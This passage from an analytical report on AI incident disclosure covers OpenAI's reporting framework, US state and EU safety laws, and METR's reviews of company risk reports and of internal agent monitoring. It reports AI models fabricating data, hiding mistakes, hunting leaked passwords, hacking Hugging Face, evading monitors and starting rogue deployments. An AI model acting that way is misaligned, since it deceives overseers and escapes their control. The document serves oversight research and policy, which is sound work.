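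The label does not fully explain the difference in treatment, either. Hugging Face had a security team, an audience and a police report, so its intrusion was going to become public whatever OpenAI did, while DseWiki had a volunteer moderator deleting pages. OpenAI's behaviour is consistent both with sincerely applying its distinction and with disclosing only what others were about to reveal. An incident with serious security consequences and no victim able to publicise it would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

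Regulators may have known more than the public. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it would not say when. Outsiders can't tell whether the confidential channel worked as intended or whether OpenAI used it only after Reuters had the story. Ryan complained that OpenAI had refused to answer the question he and Casar asked after the first incident. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering Europe.

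Volunteers kept looking, and by 10 September they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds were a handful of posts, much of the evidence lacked independent confirmation, and most of the new sites had no known link to any company. About half the accounts on DseWiki had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Another developer whose agents chose less informative names might have escaped notice.

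### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published the promised framework on 16 September, together with reports on six more incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment.
2. Safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks.
3. OpenAI reports a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve. A larger investigation takes longer, and this track will generally cover complex cases that involve third parties.
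4. An employee who thinks that OpenAI should disclose a case, but is overruled, can appeal to senior leadership.

The company may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, though legal and security obligations can delay the details. It has said it favours transparency even when it isn't sure an incident matters.

This is better than having no deadline, and an outsider who learned of an incident later could check some of the dates. The six reports are also specific. In one, a model searched public code for leaked passwords to online services and invented earnings figures when it could not get the real ones. In another, models in training tried to hide their mistakes and made up missing historical data. As far as anyone outside the company knows, no victim or journalist had forced it to disclose these incidents.

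However, it is unclear whether the framework would have changed what happened with the wiki. That case involved a third party and might well have gone onto the slow track. The final appeal goes to the company's leaders, and the Reuters sources accused its executives of keeping the last incident quiet. Nobody outside OpenAI sees the cases that its reviewers reject. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no framework with explicit standards for disclosure. Chen said OpenAI hoped to inform shared standards and regulations.

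The dates of the six incidents are another reason to be cautious about reporting deadlines. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as behaviour observed in the previous six months, but the earliest took place in October 2025, eleven months before publication. A promise to report within six business days does little to make disclosure timely if the company takes half a year to notice the behaviour.

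Government bodies can also be slow to disclose incidents. In July, during a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute published its account of what went wrong in October. A careful investigation may well need three months, but a first notice does not, so the early-notice option in OpenAI's procedure is useful.

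### Whether a poor document should draw less criticism than none

Some people who follow these documents closely argue that a company should never face more hostility for publishing a poor system card than for publishing nothing. The companies that publish most give critics most of their material. If open companies get bad headlines and secretive ones do not, every developer will learn to disclose less. The loss would be worst if the leading developer did this, since its models are probably the most dangerous.

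In several of these cases, outsiders relied on the developer's own disclosures. The Midas Project built its complaint almost entirely from OpenAI's framework, system card and public statements. Nobody could have made a similar complaint about GPT-4.1, because it had no system card. The two cases also differ because the law had changed by 2026. Simula could count the details that Anthropic had stopped publishing only because Anthropic had published them before.

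The wiki incident suggests the opposite. OpenAI had already reported agents using the internet in unintended ways, in documents about other models, but the episode it had not reported led to stories about a cover-up and accusations from legislators. However, this episode was discovered, and others may not be. If being caught harms a company three times as much as disclosing, silence is still the better choice for the company whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in three. The agents on DseWiki wrote in public under OpenAI's name, whereas a model that misbehaves inside a company's own network leaves nothing for volunteers to find.

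An obvious objection to leniency is that it rewards empty documents. If a vague model card earns nearly the same treatment as a full one, companies have little reason to do the extra work. Google's late documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have satisfied a critic who checked only whether a document existed.

Both sides can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a full card burdens a company with 30 points of work and lost secrets, a vague card with 5, and silence with none. Criticism adds points to each option, and the company picks the one with the lowest total.

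| How critics behave | No card | Vague card | Full card | The company chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard on vague cards, easy on silence | 0 + 20 = 20 | 5 + 50 = 55 | 30 + 10 = 40 | No card |
| Easy on both | 0 + 20 = 20 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 30 + 10 = 40 | Vague card |
| Hard on vague cards, harder on silence | 0 + 80 = 80 | 5 + 50 = 55 | 30 + 10 = 40 | Full card |

The first row shows the danger raised in the argument, and the second shows the danger in the reply. The third avoids both because critics remain demanding about poor cards but are harder still on companies that publish nothing. For example, a reviewer who criticises a developer for a training mistake it has admitted would add that a named rival has not revealed whether it made the same mistake. This takes more effort than reviewing a single card and is less likely to make a good headline. Even then, a company with enough to hide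 would choose the vague card.

Critics can also judge the faults a company discloses separately from how well it discloses them. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting that its models fabricated data, but not for leaving readers to guess when it learned about the wiki. Admission alone shouldn't excuse the conduct, or companies could use disclosure to avoid accountability. The aviation scheme addresses this by giving limited immunity to pilots who report honest mistakes. The attorneys general pursuing OpenAI over Hugging Face have no agreed form of leniency to offer, so other developers will judge the benefits of prompt disclosure partly by how those investigations end.

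## Laws on what must be published, redacted or sent only to regulators

OpenAI largely decided for itself when to tell the public about its incidents in 2026. Laws in three American states and the EU now take some of these decisions away from developers by specifying what safety information a company must publish, what it may redact and what it must send only to officials. The text of a law sets out what a company must do and what it risks by refusing, but not whether officials check compliance. Only the Californian and European rules have been in force long enough for anyone to ask whether officials do so.

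The state laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They share most of their wording. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their main duties on "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

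The EU's AI Act has similar aims. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can choose to sign, sets out one way to meet the Act's safety duties.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
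| Published | Safety framework; a report with each new model | The same, with more detail in the framework | The same as California, plus a redacted yearly audit | Summaries, where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risk |
| Sent only to officials | Summaries of risk from internal deployment; incident reports | The same | The same | Full framework; a report on each model; incident reports |
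| Outsiders with a right to the full text | None | None so far | The auditor | The EU's AI Office |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

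### What California makes public

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including setting danger thresholds and testing for them, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased models from theft and managing risks from internal deployment. Developers choose the thresholds and safeguards themselves. They must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. A developer could apparently loosen a rule, release a model the next day and publish the new rule four weeks later.

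A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every developer covered by the law must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risk, what they found, how much outside evaluators were involved and what else they did to follow their framework. A system card that includes all this counts as the report.

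The deadline clearly improves on the White House promise, which set no date. A large company that published its safety results weeks after release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now probably be breaking the law, unless it could argue that the early version was available mainly for evaluation. But the law requires little detail in the report. A summary can leave out sample sizes, margins of error and the score that would have changed the company's conclusion, so a report could comply with SB 53 and still miss most of STREAM's criteria. Companies also don't have to publish reports on models they use only internally.

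### Redactions and misleading statements

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full text for five years. New York and Illinois copied this rule almost word for word.

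Labelling a redaction is better than leaving it unmarked, but the label may not help readers much. If a company cuts a paragraph and writes "details of internal monitoring, removed for cybersecurity", that description is accurate whether the paragraph explained how the monitoring software works or admitted that the software had failed. Trade secrets are probably the easiest justification to abuse, because almost any detail of a test could be useful to a competitor.

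SB 53 does not require the company to show the full text to anyone, but a company that hides something embarrassing has to keep the evidence against itself for five years. The attorney general might obtain that evidence in an investigation, though they would first need a reason to open one.

The rule also covers only passages that a developer wrote and then removed. Because the law requires summaries, a company can leave a bad result out of the summary and have no redaction to explain.

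The main protection against this is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. "Misleading" should cover at least some selective disclosure. A company that ran five trials and described the mildest as typical could be liable, but someone would have to tell the attorney general about the other four. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It seems to cover blog posts and interviews too, because it isn't limited to the documents the law requires.

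### What California's officials see

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose. New York and Illinois also let developers propose a different schedule, but officials there must agree to it.

The office must limit these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and California exempts the summaries from its public records law. This is close to the confidential channel in Ding's model, where rivals can learn too much even from the existence of a report. The office must publish a yearly account of incidents in anonymised, combined form, but it does not have to reveal how many internal-deployment summaries it received or whether it questioned any of them.

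Officials also receive incident reports, normally within 15 days of discovery. If anyone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
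- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Under the first definition, SB 53 would not require a developer to report that spies had stolen its model's weights until somebody got hurt, even if the model were the most dangerous in the world. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody and also fell outside the law, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that this was a mistake.

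New York and Illinois use the same four definitions, so their laws share this weakness. But their reporting period starts earlier. A developer there has 72 hours to report from when it learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. Under California's wording, a company with the evidence in its logs could argue that it hadn't yet "discovered" an incident because nobody had worked out from the evidence that one had happened.

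### Why legal penalties can reward vague promises

Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked mainly its reputation. In California, it can now face a penalty of up to $1 million. Because companies still write their own frameworks, they can minimize their legal risk by making no promise that anyone could prove they had broken.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two rules, "we will complete these six tests every three months" and "we will test our models regularly, as appropriate". Even with good intentions, it expects to miss a precise deadline in one year out of five, much as Anthropic missed one by three days in 2024. It thinks someone could prove a breach of the vague rule only once in a hundred years. If every proven breach brought the maximum penalty, the precise rule would cost an average of $200,000 a year and the vague one $10,000, even though the precise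 rule is more useful.

Ambiguity in a safety framework can also help a developer defend its conduct afterwards. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI relied on a reading of its framework that it conceded was not clear from the text.

However, the maximum penalty is so low that $190,000 a year would hardly affect how a large company writes, and the penalty would hardly deter a deliberate breach either. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, or less than a day's sales. Suppose a bigger company has annual revenue of $20 billion, and a major release raises this by a tenth. The new model would bring in about $5.5 million a day. If the framework called for two more weeks of tests, skipping them would bring in about $77 million, while a single $1 million penalty would equal less than five hours of the model's revenue. SB 53 doesn't explain how to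 count violations, but the attorney general would need to prove about 77 of them to cancel the gain.

A much larger fine would deter deliberate breaches but strengthen the incentive to be vague. At the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover, the same company could lose $600 million. If it still incurred the maximum penalty one year in five, the precise rule would cost it $114 million a year more than the vague one. So it would be risky to raise the fines in SB 53 without also raising the standard for what a framework must contain.

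### What limits the vagueness

The ten required subjects set a minimum. A framework without thresholds would probably not be a "compliant document", and failing to publish a compliant document is itself a violation. But California's law only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject. New York's requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which gives the state a better argument against a vague framework.

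Developers also find it harder to weaken a framework they have already published. A developer that replaces a precise rule with a vague one has to publish a justification, and groups such as the Future of Life Institute compare the versions. This protects only existing promises, so a new developer can start with a vague framework and never have to explain it.

Anthropic and OpenAI can now put ambitious promises in a separate, voluntary document, and SB 53 doesn't oblige them to keep those promises. But the law's ban on misleading statements makes this separation somewhat less useful. If a company broke a voluntary promise and told customers it had kept it, that statement could violate the law.

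Customers and employees may also want firm commitments, and their opinion could easily matter more than $1 million to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It is too early to tell which pressure is stronger. Researchers could compare frameworks from before and after January 2026, then check whether New York's wording leads companies to add detail in 2027.

### New York's power to add rules

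New York's RAISE Act was originally quite different from California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity", according to a briefing by the law firm DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she had negotiated brought the act into line with California's law, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains.

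New York's amended law creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services and makes large developers pay for it. The office can write further rules, and the law specifically mentions requiring developers to send the office their frameworks. Its staff could therefore end up reading the passages that companies redact, which no Californian official has a routine right to do. The office could also require more information after an incident. A specialised regulator that learns from the first documents it receives seems better placed to deal with vagueness than legislators who have to guess in advance, provided it uses its power to write rules.

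### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its main innovation, a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer has complied. The bill passed the state's House by 110 votes to none and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. From January 2028 the process will work like this:

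1. The developer hires an auditor with experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of advanced models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.
2. The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor reads them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.
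3. The auditor writes a report on any material departures from the law, the company's internal controls, the methods of the audit and any conflicts of interest.
4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The audit covers compliance with the redaction rule, so for the first time someone outside the company will have the full text and the job of judging whether a redaction was necessary. The auditor also has to check whether the developer followed its own framework, but a vague framework makes that check easier to pass. Because the audit only covers compliance with the law, a company could pass with a dangerous model.

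The Illinois arrangement resembles the one that failed in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but the act doesn't limit how many years the same auditor can serve, and nobody repeats a sample of the checks. If such safeguards depend on each other, as Duflo and colleagues thought, banning result-based fees alone may achieve little.

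It is also odd that a private auditor will know more than the state. Even if the attorney general asks for the report, the developer can hand over a redacted copy. Another clause protects unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some, but no clause gives officials a right to them.

### The EU's emphasis on officials

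A developer that signs the EU Code must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to its framework within five business days of confirming it. The developer also reports to the office on how it assessed and reduced each model's risks. Officials can therefore compare what a company tells the public with what it wrote internally. The public may get less than in California, however, because the Code often requires companies to publish only a summary, and sometimes nothing.

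The Code also leaves less room for vague promises. A signatory must define and justify risk tiers, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. At least once a year, it must assess whether its framework is adequate and list any times it failed to follow the framework. The framework must be "state-of-the-art", which gives officials a standard that the company didn't write. But that standard depends partly on what other developers do, so it would weaken if they all loosened their frameworks together.

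Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the attraction of signing is a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

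According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission gained the power to demand information, access models and order recalls on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply. How well the Commission can use those powers depends on its staff, who need time to read the documents closely. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. They praised the existing staff but warned that there were few of them and that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

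### Employees who report problems

Enforcing these laws depends largely on employees speaking up. They may be the only people who know that a company ran five trials and reported only one. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the whistleblower clauses as a way of enforcing the transparency duties.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report monthly and brief directors quarterly.

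The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the remedies are unclear and don't include compensatory or punitive damages, so a case could be long and expensive.

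California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation to the government, so the gap is narrower than "illusion" suggests. That law can protect an engineer on a product team who knows that a published safety claim is false. But if she sees something dangerous that breaks no law, which is quite possible when companies write their own rules, SB 53 doesn't protect her. Contractors may have even less protection because they are not employees, although outside testers are often well placed to notice a missing result.

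Illinois has similar clauses and also amended its general whistleblower law to cover reports of violations. New York's act has no whistleblower clause, though LawAI notes that the state's general law is broader than California's. The EU Code's drafters thought European protections were inadequate and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office.

### SB 53's first year

No lawsuit appears to have been filed under SB 53 by early December 2026. That could mean that companies are complying, that investigations are slow or that the attorney general doesn't think a $1 million case is worth the effort. Outsiders will learn a little more in 2027, when the first anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblowers' complaints are due, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The reports may reveal very little, because the law covers so few companies that even a vague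 description could identify one.

The most thorough assessment of SB 53 so far comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. They say it lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. They want California to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

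SB 53 fits the "trust" part of that description better than the "verify" part. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and reviews incident reports, but the law doesn't give it the power to inspect a company, repeat a test or read a redacted passage. Singer and colleagues know the subject well. Since finishing their work on the report, one of them has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI.

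The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, compared the three state laws in October. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three build oversight around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the laws limits how dangerous a model may be.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. In August 2026, OpenAI asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The timing invited suspicion, but a stricter rule would also solve a problem that OpenAI could not solve alone. A company that reports more than its rivals is the only one embarrassed, and a legal duty would prevent this by making them all report.

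California legislators introduced several bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) comments on two of them. He supports AB 1 because it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". The other, SB 27, goes far beyond disclosure. It would limit how much computing power companies can use to improve AI with AI, and could limit how fast their models advance. Mowshowitz supports it too, but admits that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier.

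### Could Washington override the states?

Three states can set a national rule in practice, because developers are unlikely to build a separate model for each state. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

The federal government has threatened this arrangement but has not yet ended it. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the agencies would have to win in court.

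Congress could act more directly through the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework and override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody had formally introduced it by early December. Federal rules would not necessarily weaken disclosure, and the state laws already let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. But if Congress passed the draft in 2027 and courts decided it covered the Illinois act, the country's first compulsory safety audits of AI developers would not begin in 2028 as planned.

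## Reviews by outsiders who saw unredacted evidence

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, outsiders in the United States usually need an AI developer's permission to read what it has redacted. Several developers have given this permission to METR, a nonprofit that studies whether companies are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR's staff can compare the public and private versions of a document to judge whether the company had good reason to cut a passage. But they see only what the company shows them, and the company usually checks their review before anyone else reads it.

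### Three reviews of Anthropic's reports

The first review, published in October 2025, covered an Anthropic risk report on sabotage. The question was whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, describe the exercise as practice for obligations the company might later take on. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it went like this:

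1. In August, Anthropic sent a small METR team the full draft with its proposed cuts. It also shared an internal review and samples of test data.
2. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability.
3. METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It managed only one interview before publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.
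4. METR sent comments, Anthropic revised its report, and METR revised its review.
5. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information and changed nothing.

The checklist led to a correction. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its motives from anyone monitoring it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It rewrote parts of the report and later published some information on the subject. Someone with only the public text could not have got an answer to that question.

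An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR still thought Opus 4 might be able to pursue misaligned goals "instinctually", without writing down any reasoning about them, but it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main objections were that the model might recognise when it was being tested and that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on its abilities. METR accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

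Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was good at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment behind this claim had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained mistakes nobody had caught.

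Anthropic revised the report after reading METR's comments, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues from its review. METR published a review of each version, and METR (2026) recommends the earlier one because it covers the report as originally received. Publishing both is good practice, because from the later review alone readers would have learned what was still wrong with the report but not how much had needed correcting.

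### A survey that looked more reassuring than it was

The third review, from May 2026, concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would therefore have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

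Five employees initially gave less sceptical answers. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one participant had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen negative answers and one missing. METR also thought that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the survey. It had no reason to believe Anthropic had pressed them hard, but had seen only summaries of the conversations.

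METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR based its agreement on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. It thus made clear that Anthropic could be right about this model and still need a better method for the next one.

### Judging the redactions

Anthropic chose what to redact in its sabotage reports, and METR assessed those redactions on four criteria: what kind of material was missing, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the reports.

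In the 2025 report, Anthropic cut details of how it filters data, trains models and conducts internal research. METR agreed that publishing them would plausibly help competitors, but asked Anthropic to summarise one of the cuts, which covered how the company had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models. Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, but did not publish the estimate. METR considered this appropriate, although it could not verify the estimate and regarded the hidden details as material to its assessment.

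The 2026 sabotage report had five redactions, four labelled as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but not intellectual property, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. These complaints are minor, but they show that an outsider can check a redaction label without revealing the passage. California requires such labels but doesn't assign anyone to check them routinely.

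METR did not judge everything that Anthropic kept private. For the 2026 sabotage report, it did not review whether the report should have included information from private correspondence. The research section it reviewed in May contained no marked redactions, yet Anthropic based its case largely on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey data. A company can therefore withhold most of its evidence without redacting anything, by leaving that evidence out of the document.

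### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose in the published report, but they had no right to veto the report itself.

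METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. It did not ask for their approval, but made minor edits in response to their comments.

In a footnote, METR acknowledges that the pilot could not provide robust accountability. A company could leave silently, for any reason, any time before it approved its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR disclosed this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. Some details that supported METR's main claims were removed without notice.

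METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest, but it stands by its conclusions.

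Letting companies leave silently creates the same problem as in Dye's model, where firms may have nothing to disclose. A company missing from the report might have declined to take part, never been invited, or left after seeing its private report. If readers can't tell these cases apart, a company with alarming results loses little by leaving. Still, METR may have needed to offer this option to get four competitors to join an unprecedented process.

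Avoiding comparisons between developers has a different drawback. Legislators can learn from an industry-wide finding that there is a problem, but customers can't use it to choose the more careful developer. Each company can also assume, or at least say, that the worst findings were about another company.

### Testing how companies monitor their agents

METR has also sent people to work inside companies and attack their monitoring systems. In a three-week exercise at Anthropic, reported in METR's *Updates* in March 2026, one staff member found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had proposed the collaboration.

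From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out a similar review at OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), they could read the company's internal code, documentation and instructions to its monitor, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report. METR described the exercise as a pilot of deep access for outsiders and did not aim to give the public a full account of OpenAI's monitoring.

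METR's researchers found ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal activity by agents using OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. The findings describe the system on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it, so they do not show how much it covers now.

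METR and Redwood had less freedom when they investigated the agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI initially planned for two days on its premises, and later invited the investigators back twice to examine more data. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models in such cases and analyse their training data. OpenAI may have had a good safety reason to restrict the model, but without access to it the investigators could not rerun the events under different conditions to find out what caused them.

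### What a redaction summary statement tells a reader

In a redaction summary statement, a reviewer tells readers whether redacted material mattered to the review's conclusions. METR states in the Frontier Risk Report that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

An invented example shows how much a reader can infer from such a statement. Suppose a developer reports that its model is unlikely to cause a serious accident this year, and an external reviewer counts any chance below 5% as low. From the public text alone, the reviewer would have estimated 1%. After reading the redacted passages, the reviewer estimates 4%, and truthfully writes:

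> We read the full report. No redacted information was important to our conclusion that the risk is low.

A reader can infer that the reviewer saw the missing passages and still considers the risk low. But the reader can't infer that the passages quadrupled the estimate, which a regulator who would have acted at 2% needed to know. The reader also can't infer that the developer shared everything, because the reviewer could honestly have written the same sentence if the private version had also left out the worst test result.

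A reviewer's clean statement is more reassuring the more likely the reviewer is to catch a problem and report it. Suppose that 20 out of 100 redacted reports hide something that would overturn their conclusions. A reviewer who catches and reports 18 of them, with no false alarms, gives clean statements to the other 2 and to the 80 sound reports. Of the 82 reports with clean statements, 2 then hide something serious, or about 2%. If the reviewer reports only 10 of the 20, perhaps because companies withhold evidence or the reviewer avoids disputes, the share is 10 of 90, or about 11%.

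METR gave a much less reassuring statement in November 2026, after spending eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

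METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different ways of analysing the benchmark data, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. A statement that most of the key evidence is missing does not mean the evidence was alarming. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. It would therefore be useful for a second expert to see it.

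### When the public version sounds more certain

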